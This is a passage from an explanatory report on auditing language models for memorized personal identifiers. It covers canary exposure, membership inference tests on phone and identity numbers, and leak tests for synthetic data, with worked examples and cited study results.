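| GPT-OSS-20B, bank messages | below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances | 13.3 bits after 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.4 bits after 128 appearances | 14.3 bits after 4 appearances |

When the code was visible, the models learned to copy it and stored almost nothing. When the researchers replaced a code after training, GPT-OSS gave the new code every time, and the screenshot model did so 91 percent of the time. When the code appeared in the input in a disguised form, such as binary, exposure was usually between the two extremes.

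Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern with numbers that follow a rule. They trained models on invented job applications in which each applicant had a portal number calculated from other details in the file. The model memorized almost no individual numbers when the rule was a simple lookup table, which it learned, but it memorized the numbers when the rule was too complicated to learn. A model may similarly learn to calculate a check digit but have to memorize a sequence code.

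A model fine-tuned to extract identity numbers from scanned forms might therefore memorize few of them, even after many repetitions. This doesn't apply to initial training on ordinary web pages. In the OpenAI experiments, the models learned to predict only the answer, and the input already contained the number. In initial training, a model learns to predict every token, including the first mention of a phone number, which it can't copy from earlier text.

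Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that canaries affect each other's exposure. In the screenshot task, they kept one group of canaries unchanged and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. The median exposure of the original group rose from 4.1 to 7.0 bits for canaries that appeared once, and from 10.0 to the maximum of 14.3 bits for those that appeared twice. In the bank task, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the canaries appeared equally often, and 13.3 bits when others appeared more often.

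The cause isn't known, though the additional canaries may train the model to memorize codes of this kind. Auditors usually plant many canaries because a single one gives a very noisy result. These findings suggest that planting many can exaggerate the risk to a real number when the training data contains no others like it.

Exposure also depends on when the canaries appear in training. In the bank task, with a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times early in training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, compared with 13.3 for those that appeared eight times near the end. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model. When it fell gradually, as is common, the early canaries had the higher median exposure, at 8.8 bits compared with 1.3 for the late ones.

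Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each canary under three conditions, with the secret visible, hidden, or replaced by another, and separately measuring whether the model prints the secret.

### Where canaries stop being useful

A canary audit measures how readily one training process memorizes one kind of string, and small changes to the process can change the result. Kapelinski and Kreutz compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that processed more records at a time, so it updated the model about an eighth as often. Average exposure was 36 to 66 percent lower in that version. Cutting the number of updates in ordinary fine-tuning accounted, on average, for the whole reduction, and adding differential privacy made no significant further difference. A tester who compared only ordinary and private training would have credited differential privacy with a reduction that came from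 fewer updates.

Canaries can also differ greatly from the records people worry about. All the canaries in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) have at least 60 tokens. The random ones use a vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens, so each contains about 1,080 bits of randomness, while a random nine-digit number has about 30. Results for such long strings are weak evidence about identity numbers. Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, compared canaries made of random words with real sequences from company emails. When given the first token, a lightly trained model reproduced almost none of the random canaries but reproduced more of the real sequences, because they followed normal grammar. A random nine-digit canary is a fair substitute for a random identity number, but it would probably understate the risk for an email address built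 from its owner's name.

The main obstacle is that someone has to plant the canary before training. Google can do this for a future version of Gemini, and companies that produce artificial records can do it before they train their models, but a journalist or regulator examining a finished model can't. Rossi and colleagues' method doesn't require a planted canary, but it works only for groups of random strings from a text the tester already has.

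Even with full control, canaries would not settle where Fernando's number came from. Suppose Google planted random phone numbers next to invented businesses and found that the model recalled 2 percent of those that appeared on one page and 60 percent of those that appeared on 50 pages. Finding Fernando's number on 50 pages in the training data would then make recall much more plausible. Finding it on one page would make recall unlikely but still possible, because the canaries give only the average for numbers like his. Without searching the training data, Google would not know which percentage applied to Fernando's number.

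## Membership inference on a single identifier

*Membership inference* uses the probabilities that a model assigns to a record to infer whether the record was in the training data, that is, whether it is a *member*. Unlike a canary audit, it can test a finished model. Researchers designed most of these tests for whole documents, and Luo and colleagues point out that few studies have applied them to personal information.

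### A score and a threshold

As *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains, a membership inference test computes a score for the record and compares it with a threshold. Exposure can serve as the score. A lenient threshold flags more members but also more records that were not in the training data. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the test flags.

Average accuracy can hide large differences in how strongly a flag indicates membership. Suppose half of the records are members. One test flags 60 percent of the members and 40 percent of the non-members, and another flags 20 percent of the members and 0.1 percent of the non-members. Both classify about 60 percent of the records correctly. But a flag from the first test multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.5, while a flag from the second multiplies them by 200. The second test therefore gives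 much better evidence about a single phone number, even though it misses four members in five.

The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent or less is more informative than the AUC, because the AUC averages over all thresholds.

### How the scores work

Suppose a tester scores a nine-digit number after the words "Ana Ruiz's number is", with one token per digit. The *loss* on a token is its negative log-probability, so a confident correct prediction has a low loss. A model with no information about the number would have a loss of 3.3 bits on every digit. If the losses are instead 3.3, 3.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, the model is unsure of the first digits and then nearly certain of the rest, like the code models that had memorized access keys.

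The simplest score is the average loss over the *n* tokens of a text *x*, and a low value suggests membership:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × log P(x)

Ana's number has an average loss of 1.0 bit. However, predictable text also has a low loss, whether or not the model was trained on it. Subtracting the loss under a reference model corrects for this to the extent that the text also has a low loss under that model. A related score divides the loss by the text's compressed size. This helps with repetitive prose but does little for random numbers, which all compress to about the same size.

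Min-K% averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20 percent. It relies on memorized text usually containing fewer improbable words than unfamiliar text. It works badly for Ana's number because a fifth of nine tokens is about two, and the two least likely digits are the first two, where the model doesn't yet have enough context to identify the number. Their average loss is 3.15 bits, close to the 3.3 bits for a model with no information.

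The neighborhood score compares the loss on a text with the loss on slightly altered copies, called neighbors. If the original's loss is much lower, that exact wording was probably in the training data. For an identifier, the natural neighbors are other valid numbers. Changing the last digit of Ana's number raises the total loss from 9.0 to about 16.0 bits, because the model gave the original digit a probability close to 1.

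| Score for the nine digits, in bits per digit | Model that memorized the number | Model with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Loss minus that of an uninformed reference model | −2.3 | 0 |
| Min-K%, lowest 20 percent | 3.15 | 3.3 |
| Loss minus that of neighbors with a different last digit | −0.8 | 0 |

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) takes much more computation. The tester trains many models in the same way as the one under test, each on a random half of a large pool of records, so about half of the models are trained on any given record. The tester fits one bell curve to the record's losses under the models trained on it and another to its losses under the rest, then checks which curve better fits the loss under the model being tested.

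Suppose a record's total loss averages 20 bits in models trained on it and 26 bits in other models, with a standard deviation of 4 bits in both groups. A loss of 19 bits is then about 4.5 times as likely from a model trained on the record as from one that wasn't. Unlike a single threshold for all records, this method accounts for how hard each record is to predict.

### Results on large training sets

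In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested all of these scores except LiRA on the Pythia models. They used passages of up to 200 words from the Pile, taking members from its training set and non-members from its test set. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUC on the Pile as a whole ranged from 0.511 for the neighborhood score to 0.558 for the reference score. Only code from GitHub gave clearly better results.

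They suggest two causes. The models were trained on a huge amount of text about once, so each passage left little trace. Much of the "unseen" text also overlapped with the training text. In the average Wikipedia passage from the test set, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

Earlier studies reported better results, but some chose their non-members from texts written after training ended. When Duan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles, the AUC of the reference score rose from 0.58 to 0.80, because the test was partly measuring how recent an article was.

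These tests could have failed because the scores were weak or because there was little to detect. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a much larger scale than before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, using 128 of them as references in each main attack. With one pass over a training set of the usual size for each model, the best AUC was 0.699, and the billion-parameter model reached only 0.553. More passes made members easier to detect. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

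High scores were not very reliable either. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest scores for one model, 713 were members. Half of the passages in the pool were members, so a random selection of 1,000 would have included about 500.

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues ran an even more direct test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's initial training, using the original data in the original order, but replaced 0.2 percent of the data with their own documents. For each pair of similar documents, they flipped a coin to decide which to insert and which to hold out. The published OLMo model was an almost ideal reference because it had been trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

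For documents that the model saw once, comparing it with a reference model gave an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Adjusting the score for each token and setting separate thresholds for arXiv, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange raised the share caught to 31.4 percent. Scores that used no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance (0.5). Repetition made detection much easier, and the test caught most inserted arXiv papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times.

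Results are better for models fine-tuned on a small dataset, where each record has more influence. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports identifying 19.8 percent of members on one dataset at a false positive rate of 1 percent, about twice as many as the best earlier method. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compares the tokens that a model predicts poorly with those of a reference model, and reports AUCs of 0.86 and 0.91 on two small models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. These results are relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer files, but they are weak evidence about detecting a phone number that appears on one web page among billions.

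### Few digits in a lot of text

An identifier gives a membership inference test only about ten tokens, compared with thousands for a document. In the OLMo experiment, seeing a document once lowered the loss by an average of 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token. That adds up to about 90 nats over 4,096 tokens but only 0.2 nats over nine digits, which would make the number 22 percent more likely, or 1.22 in a billion instead of 1 in a billion. The average comes mostly from ordinary text, and the loss might fall more on random digits because the model can't predict them without having seen them. But a single appearance could easily leave too little trace to detect.

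Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, measured the effect of length. They took file hashes, which are practically random strings, from the training data of BLOOM-176B and compared the model's loss on each with its loss on freshly generated strings. They reliably detected hashes that occurred about 90 times or more. Some 128-character hashes gave very strong results after as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. Averaging over more tokens evens out chance differences between random strings, so a hash from the training data stands out more clearly. A nine-digit number is shorter than any of these hashes, so it gives fewer tokens to average over.

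Scoring the whole page does not solve this, because the rest of the page dominates the average. Suppose a model memorizes the phone numbers on many 200-token pages as well as it memorized Ana's number. Each number's total loss falls by about 20.7 bits, but the page average falls by only 0.1 bits per token. If page averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per token, because some pages are harder to predict than others, the AUC would be about 0.56, close to chance, even though the model had memorized every number.

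Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, tested this with sentences containing details such as names, phone numbers and card numbers. They fine-tuned Pythia models on the sentences, then replaced one detail in each with another of the same type. After one pass of training, existing scores separated the original sentences from the altered ones with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.54. Comparing the detail with five alternatives of the same type raised the AUC to at most 0.58. The best method scored the text after the detail. It reached an AUC of 0.64 and identified 12 percent of the original sentences at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

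The text after a number can help because the model may predict that text better when the number matches the training data. But a tester needs the original sentence, and someone like Fernando has only the number. The test also scored highest on details with few possible values, such as sex or currency, so averages over all types may overstate how well it works for identity numbers.

### Tokenization and spelling

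How a model splits a number into tokens also affects its scores. Gemma 4 makes each digit a separate token, but some models group up to three digits. With three-digit groups starting from the left, the invalid Social Security number 000123456 becomes 000, 123 and 456. Written as 000-12-3456, it becomes 000, 12, 345 and 6, plus the hyphens. A model that learned the number with hyphens may therefore give it a much lower probability without them.

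Average losses are also hard to compare between models. A random nine-digit number has a total loss of 29.9 bits, which is 3.3 bits per token if each token is one digit and 10 bits per token if each token is three digits. Comparing total losses avoids this problem. Min-K% is even less suitable here, since 20 percent of three tokens is less than one token.

A tester can try several spellings and keep the best score, but this gives a number that was not in the training data more chances to score well by luck. With five spellings, the false positive rate could be up to five times as high. The tester should therefore score each comparison number in the same five spellings and keep only its best score.

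Small errors can also cause a membership test to miss a document that was in the training data. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in training passages with a random one, the loss score no longer identified any of the passages as members, even at a threshold with a 10 percent false positive rate. A wrong digit in a phone number probably has a smaller effect, because the model assigns it a higher probability than a random word in the middle of a sentence.

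### The same number in several documents

The same phone number may appear on a shop's website, in a directory and in a customer's review. If a model trained on the directory but not the website, a test of whether it trained on the website can still give a positive result.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested membership inference on news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B many times, with and without particular versions. They set the false positive rate of LiRA, a membership inference test, to 1 percent using models fine-tuned without any version of the article. When a model had been fine-tuned on another version but not the one in question, the test wrongly flagged the missing version as training data 99.7 percent of the time. Removing near-duplicates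 and retraining did not solve this, because less similar versions remained in the data and still caused false positives.

Two pages that share only a phone number are much less alike than these articles, so a score for the whole page should be less affected. But a score for the number alone cannot distinguish the pages, because the digits are the same on both.

### Three different claims

It is easy to treat evidence for one of the following claims as evidence for another:

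- this document was in the training data
- this number was in the training data
- the model printed the number because it was in the training data

When ChatGPT gave out Novak's old phone number, the likely source was a PDF from 2016. If that PDF was in the training data, so was the number. But the number could also have been in the training data without the PDF. Even if the number was in the training data, ChatGPT could have copied it from the web instead.

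A model can contain a weak statistical trace of a text and still be very unlikely to print it. Of the 713 members that the test by Hayes and colleagues ranked highest, even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

To establish the third claim, a tester would have to know how often the model would have printed the number anyway. Let p₁ be the probability that the model prints it after a given prompt, and p₀ the probability if no copy of the number had been in the training data. If the copies only made the number more likely, then

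share of appearances due to the training copies = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If p₁ is 2 percent and p₀ is one in 10 million, as for a blind guess at seven digits, practically every appearance of the number is due to the training data. In the earlier Chinese example, a model that guesses low sequence codes would get a woman's number right one time in 17. If training on her number raises this to one time in ten, only 41 percent of the appearances are due to her record. The other 59 percent would have occurred without it.

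### When a 1 percent false positive rate is too high

Suppose a phone company tests a million customers' numbers against a model, and 1,000 of them were in its training data. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test wrongly flags about 9,990 of the other 999,000.

| Test | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 3.8 percent, with a 1 percent false positive rate | 38 | 9,990 | 0.4 percent |
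| Catches 31.4 percent, with a 1 percent false positive rate | 314 | 9,990 | 3 percent |
| Catches every member, with a 1 percent false positive rate | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9 percent |
| Catches 5 percent, with a 0.001 percent false positive rate | 50 | 10 | 83 percent |

The first two rows use the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured for whole documents, and tests would probably do worse on single phone numbers. Even if a test caught every member, about ten out of eleven of its flags would be wrong. The test in the last row misses 95 percent of members, but the company could act on most of the flags it raises.

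The probability that a flagged number was in the training data depends on how common members are. If a number already had a 50 percent chance of being in the data, a flag from the first test would raise that chance to 79 percent. A tester might start with a 50 percent estimate after finding the number on a page that web crawlers commonly collect.

A tester would need to check about 300,000 non-members of the right kind, without a single false positive, to be 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 0.001 percent.

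### Why outsiders can't measure the false positive rate

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that outsiders cannot establish the false positive rate for a commercial model. They define this rate as the probability that the test would flag a particular record if the company had trained the model without it. Measuring it requires retraining the model many times without the record, and outsiders have neither the training data nor the money to do so.

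Testing other records known to be absent from the training data doesn't establish the false positive rate for the record in question. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which half of all models trained without one text have a low loss on it, while every other absent text always has a high loss. A tester who treats low loss as a sign of membership and checks only the other texts will measure a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for this text is 50 percent.

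Comparable texts that were absent from the training data are also hard to find. Texts written after training ended differ in topic and style. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the difference, but then the test works only for texts from around that date, and the company may have collected the source being tested long before the cutoff. An author could use unpublished drafts, but a finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might assign it a higher probability without having been trained on it.

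Publication causes a further problem because readers write about the published text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have picked Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because many reviews and fan pages on the web contain the name. Comparing the probabilities of the two names would therefore wrongly suggest that the model was trained on the books.

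The argument is strongest for closed models. When the training method and data are public, a tester can get much closer to the right comparison. Banaei and colleagues used another official OLMo run, trained on the same data in a different order, as the reference model. This reference kept 92 percent of the ideal reference's advantage over chance. But few widely used chatbots have public training data.

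### Randomly issued numbers

Zhang and colleagues describe an exception that applies directly to identifiers. Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The tester ranks one of these numbers among all those the publisher could have drawn, as for exposure, and flags it if it is among the *k* most likely. If X is the set of possible numbers and |X| is its size, then

false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

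A randomly drawn number that had no influence on the model is equally likely to have any rank. If there are a billion possible numbers, flagging only the top million therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 0.1 percent, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

The tester doesn't need to know that the alternatives were absent from the training data. Any that were present will tend to rank above the number being tested, which makes that number's own presence harder to detect but does not increase the false positive rate.

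Aadhaar numbers, version-4 UUIDs and many access keys fit this description well. The test also works when other pages repeat the number, provided the claim is only that the number was somewhere in the training data. The test can't show which document it came from.

However, partial copies of an identifier can make the test give a misleading result. Suppose a web page shows only the last four digits of an Aadhaar number. About 8 million of the 80 billion valid numbers share those digits. A model that learned them from this page might rank all 8 million above the rest, which would put the real number in the top 0.01 percent even though the full number was never in the training data.

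The bound also doesn't apply to a number that someone tests because the model printed it, such as Fernando's. It doesn't hold if the tester tries many prompts and reports the best result, unless they correct for the number of attempts.

Rossi and colleagues found that the test may rarely detect a single string, even when the bound holds. Longer formats gave stronger signals in their experiments, as in the BLOOM study.

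### Numbers with a structure

For structured identifiers, X should contain only the numbers that were equally likely given what the model could know about the person. If *k* is 1, the lowest false positive rate that the bound can guarantee is 1 / |X|.

| Identifier | Equally likely alternatives | Lowest guaranteed false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Version-4 UUID | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | effectively zero |
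| Aadhaar number | 80 billion | 1 in 80 billion |
| Social Security number issued since June 2011 | about 420 million | about 1 in 420 million |
| Older Social Security number, with the first five digits known | at most 9,999 | 1 in 9,999 at best |
| Chinese number, if 17 women share the district and birth date and have the lowest codes | 17 | about 1 in 17 |

The figure for older Social Security numbers is optimistic because the Social Security Administration assigned the last four digits in order. If the alternatives don't follow that order, a real number could look memorized even if it wasn't. Phone numbers have a similar problem, because phone companies receive them in blocks and may not assign them at random within a block.

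Zhang and colleagues also apply this reasoning to a model's output. If a tester tries several prompts and the model prints the correct string, the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts divided by the number of plausible answers. For 1,000 prompts and a Social Security number, this is about 1 in 889,000. But the estimate assumes that all answers are equally likely, an assumption that can fail badly, as Acquisti and Gross showed by predicting Social Security numbers from dates and states of birth.

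The Chinese format has too few alternatives for a convincing test of one person, but a tester can combine results from several pairs of women, each pair sharing a district and birth date. If registration order were unrelated to names, a model that had not memorized the numbers would match a pair's names and numbers correctly half the time. It would get ten pairs out of ten right about once in 1,024 tries.

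Combining results also worked for documents in the OLMo experiment. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. A hospital or phone company could test its records this way, but the result would show only that the model had trained on records from the collection, not which patients' or customers' numbers it had memorized.

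## Auditing synthetic data that contains identifiers

A hospital that wants to share patient records without compromising patients' privacy can publish *synthetic data*, artificial records that a program called a generator produces to resemble the real ones. The generator may be a language model that the hospital has trained further on its records or has given some of them in a prompt. Auditors often have the real and synthetic records but not the generator, so they can't compute the probabilities needed for exposure and most membership tests. They have to look for leaked identifiers by comparing the two sets of records.

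Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, warn that people often wrongly assume synthetic data is private by default. The risk depends on whether the generator used real records. A general-purpose model that writes fictional patients can't leak a hospital's records if it was never given them, though it could still output identifiers memorized from the web.

### Why a small distance means little for an identifier

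Two common measures compare whole records. The *identical match share* counts the synthetic records that also appear in the real data. The *distance to closest record* (DCR) is the distance from a synthetic record *s* to the most similar real record *r*:

DCR(s) = minimum of dist(s, r) over all real records r

Tools typically use ordinary geometric distance for numeric columns and add 1 for each categorical column that differs. Suppose a real patient is 47 years old, has visited three times and has the identity number 666-40-0013 (no real Social Security number starts with 666). The table compares three made-up synthetic rows with this record.

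| Row | Age | Visits | Identity number | Distance with raw numbers | Distance with scaled columns | Distance with the identity number as a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 3 | 666-39-9987 | 26 | almost 0 | 1 |
| B | 71 | 12 | 666-40-0013 | 25.6 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| C | 47 | 3 | 666-90-0013 | 500,000 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The scaled version divides age by 100, visits by 20 and the identity number by a billion. Row B contains the patient's identity number, but with unscaled values it is about as far from the patient's record as row A, which has a different person's number. With scaling, B is the most distant of the three rows. Treating the identity number as a category brings B closer, but then row C, which has only one wrong digit, is as far away as A. The numeric gap between two identity numbers gives almost no evidence of whether a generator copied one from the other.

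None of the rows counts as an identical match, because none matches the real record in every column. An auditor should therefore compare the identity numbers separately and allow for coincidental matches. If a hospital has 50,000 patients and a generator produces 50,000 distinct random Social Security numbers, about 2.8 of them will belong to patients by chance.

To estimate the chance rate, auditors can set aside *holdout records*, real records that the generator never receives. In a common version of the test, the synthetic data passes if it has no more identical matches with the training records than the holdout records have. This test doesn't work for identity numbers because no two patients share one. The holdout records therefore never match the training records, and a single coincidence makes the synthetic data fail. The harmless generator with 2.8 expected coincidences would fail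 94 percent of the time.

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes a baseline that suits identifiers better, which is to compare each synthetic record with the training records and with an equally large holdout set. If about half of the synthetic records are closer to a training record than to a holdout record, the test shows no sign of copying. For identity numbers, the auditor can count exact matches with each set. Three matches with each would be consistent with chance, while 40 with the training set and three with the holdout set would mean that the generator had copied most of the 40.

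Deleting every synthetic record that matches a real one also leaks information, according to the same paper, because a record's absence can reveal that it was in the training data. Suppose a clinic has 300 patients with four-digit patient numbers. Its generator produces 100,000 rows with numbers spread evenly over all 10,000 possibilities, and the clinic deletes the rows with real patients' numbers. Of the other 9,700 numbers, an average of about 0.4 would be missing by chance, so a list of the missing numbers would be an almost perfect list of patients. With nine-digit numbers, nobody could publish enough rows for the missing numbers to identify patients.

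### Leaks that distance tests miss

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) checked whether distance tests detect leaks that membership inference can find. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from three collections of real records, using three older generators. The usual test compares distances at the fifth percentile, so it looks at the synthetic records unusually close to real ones. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and collection, every synthetic dataset passed both this test and a stricter one that also counted identical matches.

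For one combination, they ran a membership test on all 1,000 training records. For each record, the test measures how well synthetic datasets generated with that record can be distinguished from those generated without it. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of the records and at least 0.8 for 54, although every dataset had passed the distance tests.

Newer generators gave similar results. All 20 datasets from two diffusion models, which generate records by gradually removing noise, passed the distance test. A membership test with access to the models' internals still identified more than 20 percent of the training records, with no false positives, in all ten datasets from one model and in more than half of the datasets from the other. Each test included only 200 records from outside the training data, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5 percent.

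In one of their examples, which is very relevant to identifiers, only one person in a sample of US census records had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When the training data included this person, the generator CTGAN produced at least one record with that value in 92 percent of the synthetic datasets. When the training data left the person out, it never did. Anyone who knew that the value was unique and saw it in the synthetic data could therefore tell that this person's record had been used. The distance tests missed this because one column has little effect on the total distance, and the synthetic records with the rare value weren't the closest to the person's real record.

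Every value in an identity number column is unique in this way. IndHist, the simplest generator that Yao and colleagues tested, draws each column's values independently from those in the training records. If someone left identity numbers in the data and IndHist treated them as categories, every number in its output would belong to a real patient. But each number would appear next to a random mixture of other patients' details, so the rows might well be far enough from the real records to pass a distance test.

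Yao and colleagues recommend membership inference instead of distance tests. However, their test for the older generators requires training 1,000 copies of the generator for each record examined. An auditor who has only the synthetic data would also need to know what kind of generator the publisher used and have similar records to train it on.

### Comparing digits instead of values

*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs neither the generator nor any extra models. The test writes each record as a string of characters and scores each real record by its *edit distance* to the closest synthetic record. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. A small distance suggests that the generator used the real record.

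Edit distance ranks the three rows in the earlier example sensibly. When the rows are written with commas between columns, row C is one edit from the real record, row B is four and the unrelated row A is six. Row B would be further away if the table had more columns, so a test for identifiers should compare only the identity numbers.

Ward and colleagues first tested generators that receive real rows in a prompt and produce more like them. They used TabPFN-v2, a model designed for tables, and two general language models, including Llama 3.3. They planned 315 runs per model, covering 35 public datasets, three sample sizes (32, 64 and 128 rows) and three random seeds, but Llama 3.3 failed on five datasets and TabPFN-v2 on one. For each run, they checked how well edit distance separated the rows in the prompt from the same number of holdout rows.

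| Generator | Mean AUC, all runs | Mean AUC, 20 leakiest runs | Prompt rows identified with no false positives, 20 leakiest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64 percent |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1 percent |

Selecting the 20 leakiest runs makes any model look worse. With so few rows per run, the top 20 of 315 would have a mean AUC of roughly 0.61 even without leakage, so GPT-4o-mini's 0.60 is unremarkable. An average of 0.97 is far higher than chance could produce. Llama leaked more with 32 rows in the prompt than with 128.

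In these experiments, the digits most likely came from the prompt rather than the model's training, so a hospital with this problem would have to fix its prompts.

Three membership tests based on numeric values, including one that uses distance to the closest record, agreed with each other almost perfectly, so an auditor would have learned little from running more than one. They agreed much less with edit distance. On a baseball dataset, edit distance perfectly identified the 128 rows that TabPFN-v2 had seen, while the numeric tests missed the leak.

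Ward and colleagues also tested generators they had fine-tuned on five datasets. RealTabFormer, based on the small language model GPT-2, leaked the most. Its AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, and at a false positive rate of 10 percent the test identified between 17 and 35 percent of the training records. Its training safeguard, which is based on distance to the closest record, evidently did not prevent it from reproducing digits. The other language models without formal privacy protection had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.64. CTGAN and another generator that doesn't write records as text had AUCs close to 0.5.

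Leakage increased with the amount of synthetic data. For one dataset, the AUC was up to 0.2 higher when RealTabFormer generated ten times as many rows as it had trained on than when it generated an equal number. If a publisher provides a small sample for an audit and then releases a much larger dataset, that dataset could therefore contain leaks that the audit could not have found.

### What should carry over to identity numbers

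The datasets contained measurements such as house prices and protein properties, not identity numbers. The closest substitute was a simulated dataset whose columns held random values around ten billion, with a standard deviation of one billion, so the digits after the first one or two were practically random. Detection improved as Ward and colleagues added columns, up to about 100 digits per row. They conclude that long numbers, including identifiers, create more opportunities for memorization. But the test also has more digits to compare in a longer row, which may explain some of the improvement. Detection is difficult for a row as short as a single nine-digit number.

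The advantage of comparing digits should carry over, because it doesn't depend on what the digits mean. Near matches need more caution because many can occur by chance. In the hospital example, with 50,000 real and 50,000 invented Social Security numbers, about 225 pairs would differ in exactly one digit by chance. Comparing the invented numbers with those of 50,000 holdout patients should produce about as many near matches, so only a clear excess among the training patients is evidence of copying.

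Formatting can also hide a copy. Ward and colleagues point out that their test treats 17.5 and 17.500 as different. With identity numbers, the hyphens may differ, or software may treat the number as a quantity and drop its leading zeros. An auditor should remove punctuation and restore missing leading zeros before comparing the numbers.

### Changing the digits

Ward and colleagues tried two defenses. One changes digits at random after the data is generated, with a higher probability for larger values. It reduced leakage but distorted the data badly. The other makes unlikely digits more likely while the model is generating the record. It reduced the AUC from as much as 0.79 to 0.55, with almost no loss by one measure of how well the synthetic data matched the real data. The researchers strengthened this defense until the edit distance test scored below a set threshold, so the result shows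 that it works against that test but not whether it would work against others.

Neither defense makes much sense for identity numbers. If each digit has a 10 percent chance of changing, 39 percent of copied nine-digit numbers will stay unchanged. In one version, the program replaces each selected digit with the next one up, so someone who knew this would have only 512 possible originals to check per number. Changing a digit can also turn one person's Social Security number into another's. Altering a few digits of a house price protects some privacy while keeping some accuracy, but an identity number usually contains no statistical information worth preserving, so the publisher can replace the whole number.

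### Weak traces in synthetic text

Synthetic text, such as artificial emails or doctors' notes, has no identity number column to compare. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted canaries in movie reviews and news articles, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on them and had it write synthetic reviews and articles. They then tried to determine from the synthetic text alone which canaries had been in the training data.

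The best of their tests counts pairs of neighboring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that word *b* follows word *a* as

P(b | a) = (occurrences of "a b" + 1) / (occurrences of a + size of the vocabulary)

The test multiplies these probabilities to score the whole canary, then compares that score with scores from text written by four reference models. With 12 copies of each canary in the training data, the AUC was at most 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news. A test with access to the model itself reached 0.91 to 0.999. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

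Making canaries as unlikely as possible, as is usually advised, helps when the auditor can query the model. But the most unlikely canaries were almost undetectable from the synthetic text alone, because the model, although it had memorized them, was unlikely to generate anything like them when asked for an ordinary movie review. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave some canaries an ordinary opening, which the model might generate anyway, and an unlikely ending, which it would have to memorize.

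The benefit was modest. For reviews, the AUC was 0.76 for canaries with 30 ordinary words followed by an unlikely ending, compared with 0.67 for those with no ordinary opening and 0.74 for entirely ordinary ones. For news, the best mixture had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 and 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the mixtures did no better than the best of the unmixed canaries. That threshold allows only about five false positives among the roughly 500 canaries left out of training, so these comparisons are noisy.

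A sentence that gives a phone number, such as one beginning "You can reach me at", has an ordinary opening followed by digits that are hard to predict. It should therefore be a better canary for synthetic text than a string of random words, but the experiments did not test this. They found almost no verbatim copying. On average, only 0.1 of the eight-word sequences in a canary appeared anywhere in the synthetic text, whether or not the model had trained on it. The test detected slight shifts in word pairs, so a positive result would not mean that a reader could find the phone number in the text.

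### Training a second model on the synthetic text

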